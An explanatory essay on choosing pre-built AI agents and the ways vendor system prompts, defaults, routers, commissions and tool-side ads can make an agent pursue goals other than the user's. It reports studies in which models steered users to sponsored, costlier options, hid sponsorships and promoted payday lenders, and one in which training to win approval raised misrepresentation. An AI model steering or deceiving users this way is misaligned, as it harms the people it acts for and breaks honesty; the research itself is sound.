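# Choosing Pre-built Third-Party AI Agents and Their Hidden Mismatches with the Chooser's Goals

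## What pre-built agents are and what the person choosing one cannot see

An AI agent is software that takes actions for somebody. It can search and compare, but unlike a chatbot that only writes text, it can also send a message, place an order or pay a bill. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a handbook chapter on the economics of agents, describes them as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments on behalf of a principal, the economist's word for the person or firm an agent acts for. Building an agent takes time and some skill, so people and firms often choose a pre-built one.

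A pre-built AI agent is one that another party has finished and offers to anyone who wants it. The chooser is the person or firm that picks the agent and for whom it then acts. The vendor is the party that built or configured it, and a store is any marketplace, directory or platform that lists it. People who use estate agents and stockbrokers have long worried about whether the agent works for them or for someone else. With a software agent, the chooser often has little more than a listing and a short trial to judge this by.

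A traveller who wants a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there for four nights installs a free travel-booking agent from a store, connects her payment card and asks for the cheapest suitable trip. The agent has several layers. The bottom layer is a base model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and used in many products. The vendor probably did not make this model, since almost all of the prominent agents in the AI Agent Index (2025), a catalogue that outside researchers compile, depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The vendor builds a scaffold around the model, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a text generator book a room. The scaffold includes defaults, which are settings or rules that apply unless the chooser changes them, such as how many stops a flight may have or which hotels come first.

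Shahidi and colleagues distinguish providers that train their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from firms that customise a model someone else trained, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. The vendor in the example belongs to the second group, so the traveller depends on a model maker, a vendor, a store and the hotel-booking service that the agent calls.

### Where people obtain finished agents

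OpenAI's GPT Store, the best-known store of this kind, is about to close. It launched in January 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, and users had already made over 3 million of them by then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for a purpose with instructions, reference files and selected tools. Many are hardly agents, since a GPT with only instructions and files can do no more than answer questions, but one that the builder has connected to outside services can act. Users either pay OpenAI for a ChatGPT plan or use the free one. The builder, who may be a company or a private person, may earn money through an outside service that the GPT leads users to.

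In early December 2026 the store still works, but OpenAI is phasing it out. Owners of personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and creation in the affected Enterprise workspaces ended on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Existing GPTs remain usable until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to retire them. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) still gave that date on 2 December. The deadline is later for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services, and for customers with an approved deferral. OpenAI's pages of early November gave this later deadline as 11 February 2027, but Blanco gives 28 February, so OpenAI may have moved it.

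The successor is a directory of plugins. A plugin bundles skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, with connected apps that reach outside accounts such as Slack or Gmail. OpenAI had begun accepting app submissions from outside developers in December 2025 (VentureBeat, 2025). Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) describes the change as a move from a shop of small specialised chatbots to one general assistant that loads skills and tools when it needs them. The chooser therefore picks a component of that assistant, and ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever the plugin seems relevant to a request.

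People who relied on somebody else's GPT cannot migrate it themselves. Its creator has to migrate it and share the result again, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. According to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the notice to users, the replacement may also behave differently, and OpenAI does not accept every plugin that creators submit to the directory. So a satisfied user of an old GPT has to choose again, even if the name stays the same. Google's users may face something similar. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a trade guide, says that Gems, Google's counterpart to custom GPTs, will be retired from March 2027 onwards.

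Business agents come mostly from large software companies. The AI Agent Index lists Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot Agents, SAP's Joule Agents and HubSpot's Breeze Agents, among others. The customer firm pays the platform for agents that work on the firm's own records. Some come finished, and the firm's staff assemble others from supplied parts. The Index reports that users configure these agents at low autonomy, but that once deployed the agents often run at much higher autonomy, triggered by events with no human involved. The person who approved an agent may never have watched it work in that mode.

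Smaller vendors can sell agents through general platforms. One such platform, Pickaxe (2026), lets builders offer an agent under their own brand and charge customers for access by subscription, single payment or usage. These customers could be the clients of a coach or an agency.

Trading-bot platforms offer programs that place buy and sell orders through the customer's own account at an exchange or broker. Some bots follow a fixed rule, such as buying whenever a price falls by a set percentage, and contain no language model. They still raise the same difficulty, because they spend the chooser's money without asking each time. The platform's staff may write the bot, or another customer may publish a strategy for others to copy. Depending on the platform, the operator may earn a subscription, the strategy's author a fee and the exchange a commission on each trade. No central shop exists whose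 opening or closing would determine the state of the whole industry.

The market for templates and installable skills is the loosest of these. A template is a ready-made workflow that a user copies into an automation tool and can then edit. A skill may hold procedures, examples, reference files and scripts, and Info Data describes it as closer to an operating manual than to a chatbot. Many templates and skills are free, and the author is often another user or a small firm. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) compares a marketplace for such add-ons to an app store for actions, since each add-on lets an existing agent do new things with the user's own access. In early February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious extensions in one public marketplace.

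### What the listing shows

Before she installs her agent, the traveller sees its name, description, rating and price, but not the other four items in the table. All the entries are invented, though each hidden item has a counterpart in real stores.

| Item | In the travel agent | Can the chooser see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Finds and books the best trip for your budget" | Yes |
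| Rating | 4.7 out of 5 | Yes |
| Price | Free | Yes |
| System prompt | Offer a partner hotel first if it costs at most 15% more than the cheapest comparable room | No |
| Model version | Whatever model the platform currently supplies | No |
| Partner agreements | A hotel group pays the vendor a commission on each booking | No |
| Update policy | The vendor may change the hotel ranking on its own server at any time | No |

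The system prompt is the standing text that the vendor writes and the model receives before the user's first message. In a custom GPT, this field is called "Instructions". OpenAI tells builders that the description appears in store listings before anyone opens the GPT, while the instructions apply to every conversation and guide its "tone, structure, and decision-making". Within a firm's own workspace, using a GPT and viewing its configuration are separate permissions, which OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists as "Can chat" and "Can view settings". An ordinary user of a stranger's GPT can chat with it but cannot view its settings. Pickaxe tells people who want to rebuild a GPT shared with them that access to a conversation does not establish access to the creator's configuration.

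Even the vendor may not control the model version. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. In 2026, it retired GPT-5.1 from ordinary chats and GPTs on 11 March and withdrew GPT-4o from the custom GPTs of business and education customers on 3 April. A user who tested a GPT in February could therefore have been relying on a different model by May, even though the GPT's name and rating had not changed.

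Partner agreements are even harder to see. OpenAI states that it does not audit or control how the outside services behind a GPT use or store data, and advises people to use only services they trust. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a request before sending it, so the traveller might learn that her agent is contacting a booking service, but not what that service pays the vendor. For plugins, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* shows a sample of the form that developers fill in. The sample includes a field, meant for OpenAI's reviewers, for whether the plugin sells products or processes payments, but no field for commissions that the developer receives from others.

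Many plugins work through a server that the developer runs, connected by a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). OpenAI scans that server daily after publication, and eligible changes go live without a new release once they pass automated checks. The checks OpenAI describes concern the definition of each tool, such as "search hotels". If a server began to put a different hotel group first without changing the tool's definition, it might well pass them.

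Plugins are still somewhat more open than GPTs were. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a user can review a plugin's description, skills, apps and setup requirements before installing it, and a creator can share the whole package as a file. The skills in that file are readable text, so a traveller who had it could find the partner rule if it were written in a skill, but not if it ran on the vendor's server.

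A firm's administrators can decide whether to allow an outside agent, and have less control over what it does once allowed. For example, the owner of a ChatGPT workspace can ban third-party GPTs or allow only approved ones, but the setting that stops GPTs from using connected apps applies only to GPTs created in that workspace.

### Wrong settings, poor skill and a different goal

A bad booking can come about in three quite different ways, and only one of them is a hidden mismatch.

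Suppose first that the traveller picks 9 June when she meant 9 July. The agent books the June date as instructed, at a good price. This is a configuration error because the fault lies in her instructions, and she can fix it by changing them.

The agent may instead be bad at its job. After OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.6, a user complained on the company's forum, in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), that a custom GPT fetched data from an outside service and then failed to use it on the next turn. A travel agent with this defect might look up fares and then ignore them when booking. Nobody gains from such a failure, which suggests that the cause is incompetence.

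Now suppose the traveller's instructions are right, and the agent finds every hotel and reads every price correctly. The cheapest comparable room costs €120 a night and the partner's room costs €135, which is 12.5% more and so within the 15% that the system prompt allows. The agent books the partner's room, and the traveller pays €60 extra over four nights. She receives a valid confirmation for a decent hotel on the right dates and may well leave a five-star review. This is a hidden mismatch because the agent competently pursued something other than what she asked for, and she had no way to see this when she chose it.

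Shahidi and colleagues write that people want an agent to be "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". They give two reasons why an agent may fail to recover what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to state her preferences in full, or the agent may misinterpret what she did state. They expect the second problem to shrink as models improve. This analysis seems right but incomplete. Neither reason explains the partner hotel, because the agent correctly identified that she wanted the cheapest room but was not faithful to that goal. A better model would not fix this and, if anything, would apply the vendor's 15% rule more reliably.

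The same paper does discuss unfaithful agents, chiefly those that a platform provides to its own customers and that may steer them towards the platform's interests. It describes an agent that the user brings from elsewhere as having "perfect (or at least better)" alignment with her preferences. This seems too generous for an agent from a store, which can be independent of the platform where it shops but still have ties to a seller there. The traveller's agent belongs to no hotel site and can search all of them, but its vendor has a contract with one hotel group.

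Some mismatches are criminal. Bouzoukas recounts press reports that some extensions on the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that users extend with add-ons, posed as helpful tools but delivered software that steals passwords. These extensions did what their makers built them to do. Bouzoukas also imagines a finance team that installs a "malicious or poorly designed" extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. At that point, the team cannot tell whether the extension is malicious or poorly designed. Harm alone does not show a mismatch, and much of the evidence that agents fail their users is evidence of poor skill.

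The line between hidden and visible mismatches is not perfectly sharp. If the listing had stated that the agent favours partner hotels and the traveller had skipped that sentence, the mismatch would still exist but would not be hidden. If partner offers had been switched on in a menu she never opened, the case would fall somewhere in between. A hidden mismatch also doesn't require bad faith. The vendor might have copied a hotel-booking template that already contained the 15% rule without reading that part.

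## Where an agent's goals are set, and how its defaults decide for the user

The travel agent's 15% rule was in its system prompt, but the vendor could have produced the same booking in other ways, such as by connecting the agent only to sites that show the partner's hotels first. A pre-built agent's goals depend on the base model's training, the vendor's instructions, the tools and several settings that look purely technical, and different parties control them.

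### From the model's training to the latest update

The maker of the base model trains it towards certain behaviour. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec, so a chooser can learn something about the base model's intended behaviour even when the vendor discloses nothing. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models don't always follow the Spec. Training may not yet reflect the latest text, or may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in a new situation.

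The chooser can't settle the matter by inspecting the model. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that whoever delegates a task to a model usually doesn't see its reasoning, and that the model typically composes its explanations after the fact. The paper is about AI agents that supervise other agents, but a human chooser can't see the model's reasoning any better. She can sometimes switch models, though. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that 9 of the 30 agents it catalogued let users choose between model providers.

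The system prompt can contain any goal that the vendor can put into words, and the chooser usually can't read it. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed. The other seven, including n8n and Browser Use, publish their framework, but that need not include the text a particular vendor adds. Some business platforms let customers write part of the prompt. With HubSpot's Breeze Agents, the customer's staff fill in fields in a template and inherit the rest of the instructions. OpenAI can also insert a message that outranks the vendor's, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that developers may not know such a message exists.

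An agent's tools and data sources matter because the model can compare only the hotels they return. An agent with access to three booking sites will honestly call a room the cheapest when it is the cheapest on those three. The vendor picks the sites, and each site controls what it returns. A chooser may be able to see some of this afterwards. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice at the usage limit. Even a full record lists only the sites the agent visited, so the traveller would have to know the market to notice which ones it left out.

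A vendor may also use a router, which is code that sends easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a more expensive one. The vendor or the model's maker writes the rule, and an ordinary user may have no way to see it. Suppose the travel vendor sends every booking under €1,000 to the cheaper model, which then overlooks a city tax. The mistake itself reflects poor skill, but somebody else chose to risk it on her trip when they weighed cost against care.

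The chooser partly fills the memory layer herself, but the platform or vendor decides how it works. A preference can be lost when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process. The software then shortens the conversation, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know what is missing. A traveller who wrote "no flights before nine" at the start of a long planning session could end up with a seven o'clock departure. Memory can also lead the agent to assume a preference she never expressed for this trip, such as a business hotel, because her last three trips were for work.

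OpenAI added guidance on using a person's history in its Model Spec of 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should use this history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the same document in which a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, provided it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The advice to use history silently conflicts slightly with the advice to make assumptions visible, and the latter is much better for a chooser.

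Limits on spending and approval are the layer that the chooser can most often change, though the vendor sets the defaults. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds by itself once it has started. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents triggered automatically by an event can run without it. These limits protect a person from payments she doesn't want at all, but they protect her less from a slightly wrong purchase. At checkout, the traveller sees the partner's hotel at €540 but not the comparable room at €480, so she approves.

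Updates can alter any of these layers after adoption, and the model maker can also change how it intends the model to behave. OpenAI revised its Spec on 18 August 2026 and again on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October revision reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A firm that studied the Spec in September before approving an agent would have to read it again by November, and would still not know how closely the model followed the new version.

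### Whose instruction wins

Instructions in these layers can conflict, so model makers publish an order of authority. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI assigns every instruction one of five levels.

| Level | Who writes it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message the user may not see | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
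| Developer | The vendor, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules; the vendor can also switch off the defaults |
| User | The chooser, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything above; the defaults also give way to an explicit instruction from user or vendor |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Any instruction above, and even hints from context |

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for itself, so what most people call the vendor's system prompt counts here as a developer message. People who make custom GPTs also count as developers. Text from a tool or web page has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some, so an agent is not supposed to obey a hotel website's instruction to book there.

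To apply the scheme, the model first collects every instruction in the Spec and the conversation. It discards any that conflict with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level one, and any that a later message at the same level replaces, then follows the rest. If the vendor wrote "book only non-refundable rates" and the traveller asks for free cancellation, the model should discard her request. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

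There are good reasons to rank the vendor above the user. A shop could hardly offer a customer-service agent if any customer could talk it out of the refund limit. OpenAI acknowledges that users' "goals may not align with the developer's goals", but still gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. This is plausible for restrictions that users notice, since people will leave an agent that keeps refusing reasonable requests. The argument is weak in the case of the partner hotel, because the traveller meets no refusal, gets a decent room and has no reason to switch to another agent.

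A vendor can't remove the root and system rules. OpenAI describes the root rules as mostly prohibiting behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority. The vendor also can't remove extra safeguards for users under 18. An instruction to put a slightly more expensive hotel first doesn't obviously conflict with any of these.

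OpenAI places truthfulness and objectivity lower, as user-level defaults. Only an explicit instruction can override them, but that instruction may come from the vendor. The traveller is therefore only partly protected. If the vendor just ranks the partner first, the truthfulness default still applies, so the model should answer honestly if she asks whether a cheaper comparable room was available. A vendor who ordered the model to deny that such a room existed would be trying to override the default, and the order might then conflict with the root rule against breaking the law.

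OpenAI holds its own consumer products to a higher standard than those developers build with its models. In ChatGPT, it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says customisation should never override any principle above the guideline level. It says it encourages, but does not require, developers to follow the same principles in their own products. A travel agent on the vendor's own website may therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT without the same promise.

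In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI weakened a protection that matters for agents. It moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, such as cancelling an existing reservation to make a new one, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an AI model he consulted, that it makes no practical difference given what the user could already do. The change may matter more for someone using another party's agent. If vendors can still override user-level defaults, as they could under the 2025 text, the vendor can now relax this principle on the user's behalf.

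The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also ranks vendors, whom it calls operators, above users in most matters. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not manipulate them against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

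This comes closer to a duty of loyalty than a list of prohibited harms does. It still doesn't settle the partner hotel case, because promoting a partner is ordinary business, but steering someone who asked for the cheapest room towards a more expensive one arguably works against her. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, which suggests that Anthropic leaves more of such cases to the model's judgement. The chooser can't tell from either document how a particular agent will decide.

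### How defaults complete the request

Suppose the travel agent has no partner rule and its vendor earns the same whatever the traveller books. She asks for a flight to Lisbon on 9 July and a hotel for four nights, sets a budget of €900 and wants the cheapest suitable trip. Her instructions contain no mistake, but they don't determine a booking. The agent has to choose between refundable and non-refundable rates, decide how many sites to search, and rank the results, which requires deciding what "suitable" means.

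For each open question, an agent can ask, infer an answer from context or apply a default. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" for cases where the user or developer has stated no preference. Silence therefore has a definite effect: the agent acts as if the traveller had chosen the default herself. The vendor's settings might look like this (the values are invented):

| Setting | Default | Suits | Fails |
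|---|---|---|---|
| Refundability | Lowest price, refundable or not | Someone whose dates are fixed | Someone who may have to cancel |
| Sites searched | Three | Someone who wants an answer within a minute | Someone who would wait an hour to save €30 |
| Ranking | By price, among well-reviewed hotels near the centre | A first-time visitor | Someone visiting family in a suburb |

All three are sensible, but a simple calculation shows why that isn't enough. Suppose four nights cost €480 at the non-refundable rate and €520 at the refundable one. A person who cancels with probability *p* pays €480 at the non-refundable rate whether or not they cancel, and an average of €520 × (1 − *p*) at the refundable rate. The refundable rate is cheaper on average once *p* exceeds 40/520, or about 7.7%.

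The vendor knows that users cancel 5% of bookings. The refundable rate would therefore cost the average user €494, so the vendor makes the non-refundable rate the default. But individual users may differ widely from the average. If nine customers in ten cancel 2% of the time and the tenth cancels 32% of the time, the average is still 5%. On average, the default saves each of the nine about €30 per booking and costs the tenth about €126. It is still the best single setting for the whole group, but it is clearly wrong for a traveller whose employer may call her back.

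The agent reliably pursued the lowest price at the time of booking, but she wanted the lowest cost for a trip she might not take. As with the partner hotel, a better model would not fix this hidden mismatch. But here no one at the vendor gains from it, so a chooser who investigated only the vendor's income would miss it.

The user can change the agent's default in one sentence if she thinks of it and the vendor allows it. Her request overrides a rule such as "book non-refundable rates unless the user says otherwise", but not "book only non-refundable rates". Both rules produce the same bookings if she says nothing, so she can find out which one the agent follows only by asking for a refundable rate.

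People often keep a default even when they can easily see the alternative. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. By a common conversion, if half of people would opt in to an option, about 77% would end up with it if it were the default. Results varied widely, with most studies finding a positive effect, several finding no significant effect, and two finding that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Default effects were stronger in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

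A travel agent's settings resemble the stronger cases, since this is a consumer purchase and a user may well take the agent's choice as advice. But the traveller may not know that her agent chose between two rates, whereas a person filling in a form can see that there is a box to untick. The pooled figure therefore probably understates how often an agent's defaults survive, though we can't tell from it by how much.

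An agent that asked the user about every open question would avoid the problem, but it would also lose most of its usefulness. It could instead infer what the user wants, and OpenAI now wants its models to exercise judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A model that had read the traveller's calendar might guess that she needs a refundable room. But it might guess wrongly, and the new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The approach in the job-offer example seems better than either. One line in the confirmation, such as "I chose the non-refundable rate because it was €40 cheaper", would show her that there was a choice while she could still change it. However, a vendor who prefers short confirmations could remove that line without meaning any harm.

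Firms inherit such defaults too. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI, and business platforms generally leave it to the customer firm to inform people. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer protections against harmful actions as optional modules. An experienced team may welcome that freedom, but a small firm that adopts a finished agent to answer customers' emails may assume that the agent will identify itself as an AI and learn from a customer that it doesn't.

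## How the vendor's income shapes what the agent does

The vendor earned a commission on every booking at the partner hotel but nothing from the non-refundable default. The travel agent is free, but the vendor pays the model's maker for each request, so its income must come from somebody other than the traveller. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that advertising may pay for agents entirely if users soon stop caring about extra quality, or that vendors may give agents away and earn money on phones or deliveries. Other vendors charge a subscription or bill by usage. Each arrangement rewards the vendor for something slightly different from what the traveller asked for.

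### Commissions and sponsored results

A small model shows how a commission can change a booking. The agent gives every hotel a score and books the one with the highest:

score = value to the user + *w* × commission

Both amounts are in euros, and *w* is how much user value the agent will give up to earn the vendor one more euro. A fully loyal agent has a *w* of zero.

Suppose hotel A is worth 100 to the traveller and pays the vendor 2, while hotel B is worth 92 and pays 15. At *w* = 0.7, A scores 101.4 and B scores 102.5, so the agent books B. The traveller loses 8, and the vendor earns 13 more than it would have from A. The agent switches from A to B once *w* exceeds 8/13, or about 0.62.

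The agent books B when *w* times the difference in commission is larger than the difference in value, so the traveller loses at most *w* times the difference in commission on one booking, which is 9.10 here. If A were worth 110 to her, the same agent would book A. It favours the partner when the two options are worth nearly the same to her, but still books the better one when the difference is large.

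A commission is harmless if every option pays the same amount. If both hotels paid 15, the agent would book A at any *w*. A uniform percentage can still favor expensive rooms, because 10% of an expensive room is more than 10% of a cheap one.

A vendor doesn't have to write *w* anywhere. The 15% rule in the travel agent's system prompt has much the same effect up to a cap, and so does a set of booking sites that leaves out hotel A. A vendor could also mention its partners in the system prompt without specifying how the model should treat them.

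In 2026, several research teams tested how models respond to such a hint. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the one that earned commission cost almost twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced some of these, so the figures may not describe today's agents.

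The models also recommended the sponsor's flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time on average) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models the commission rate (1, 10 or 20%) and the user's wealth. They then fitted a formula similar to the one above, with one weight for the user's benefit, another for the company's, and a constant for a general tendency to favour the sponsor. Most models responded to the user's circumstances, but less consistently to the commission rate. Wu and colleagues caution that some models already favoured the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them favour it more.

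Taken at face value, this looks more like a flat bonus for any partner than a fixed *w*. With a bonus of 9, hotel B would beat a hotel A that isn't a partner, even if B paid the vendor only one euro. A vendor that hints at its partners in this way may cost its users far more than it earns.

An instruction to put the customer first helped counteract the hint in many models. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor in more than 90% of trials even when Wu and colleagues told them to consider only the customer's interests. A vendor who adds such an instruction in good faith would still have to test it.

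In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsor's flight anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%, though Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. This favoritism toward sponsors is fairly hard to notice, since a user who checked every stated fact would find no errors.

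An AI model judged these replies, and the result depends on the judge's setup. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The first attempt gave a concealment rate of only 3%, because the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, and the judge counted sponsors mentioned there as disclosed to the user. After the correction, the open-weight models concealed the sponsorship in 72% of the cases where they brought up the sponsor's flight.

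Maier and colleagues also confirmed the main result. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that rate fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. This simple request works well against a soft hint. It helps less with an agent that books without showing its options, and it can't reveal a hotel that the agent's tools never returned.

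In the most worrying result, a user in financial distress asked for help when the model's system prompt contained instructions to promote payday lenders. Both OpenAI models named such a lender in all 200 replies, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by keyword, so a warning against payday loans would also count, but their check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figure by less than 2%.

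None of these tests involved real customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were chosen by 61.2% of people using the AI model and 22.4% of those using the search engine, barely more than the 20% expected if promotion made no difference. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the AI model's effect.

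It is less clear that these people lost anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and found no significant difference between the groups. In terms of the model, this may have been like an agent choosing between hotels worth 100 and 99. The experiment shows that an AI model can strongly influence people's choices, but how much they lose depends on how much worse the sponsored option is.

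The commission may go to the owner of one of the agent's tools rather than to the vendor. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 search for advertising in publicly reachable MCP servers, the kind that many plugins work through. Of the 101,363 server addresses that answered without a login, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. These counts are lower bounds, since almost 160,000 more addresses required credentials.

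The operators of about half of those 226 servers had inserted the ads themselves. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay the operator if the user buys. An operator can add an affiliate link to a search result without changing which results appear, so many of these commissions may be harmless. Pouryousef and colleagues found only nine servers whose operators inserted sponsored items, which can change the results and their order.

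Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Requests that suggested the user intended to buy produced substantially different ads from general questions on the same subject, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. With so little disclosure, an honest vendor can pass on a tool owner's ads without knowing it, and the model can hardly warn the traveller about a payment that the tool didn't mention.

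### Schwab's robo-adviser

The best-documented precedent is a robo-adviser that used no language model. Robo-advisers are programs that pick a client's investments and rebalance them automatically. This one, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios from the large US broker Charles Schwab, kept part of each client's money in cash. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, over how they had explained that cash.

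According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's mandatory disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 attributed the cash share to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and promised that the program would seek optimal returns. They did not mention that Schwab's own analyses showed the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions, for the same amount of risk. Schwab also advertised that the service charged no advisory fee and no hidden fees.

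Schwab made money from the cash because the program moved it to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid the clients. As a hypothetical example, if a $50,000 portfolio held 10% in cash and the bank's margin were two percentage points, the bank would make $100 a year. That equals a fee of 0.2% of the portfolio, but it would not appear on a bill. According to Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

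About $52 million of the $187 million was repayment of gains with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings, and they agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. In a statement on the settlement, Schwab said clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the firm hold some of their money in cash. It also said that cash belongs in any sound investment strategy and that it does not hide the fact that it earns revenue for its services.

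Schwab's defence has some merit. In the hotel example, the traveller loses 8 on the booking, but if a loyal agent would have charged her 13, the free one still leaves her 5 better off. A commission or a cash balance can be a fair price, but a client can accept it only if she knows about it. Schwab's clients had read that the cash share came from a method meant to serve them. The mismatch was hidden because they could see the cash but not the reason for it.

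### Payment for attention and for winning customers

A vendor may instead earn more the longer people use the agent, for example from ads beside the conversation. The traveller wants her trip booked in five minutes, but the vendor earns more if she spends an hour comparing neighbourhoods. Even if nobody instructs the agent to delay, a vendor that tests two versions and keeps the one people use longer will tend to keep the slower one.

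El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this sort of selection affects a model's honesty. They trained models to win an audience's approval, rather than more of its time, in three settings, including sales. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Another model played 20 customers, who read pairs of pitches, explained their thoughts and chose one pitch from each pair. El and Zou then retrained each model on its winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts. A separate model checked the new pitches for claims that the product description did not support.

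| Model | Training | Wins against its untrained version | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

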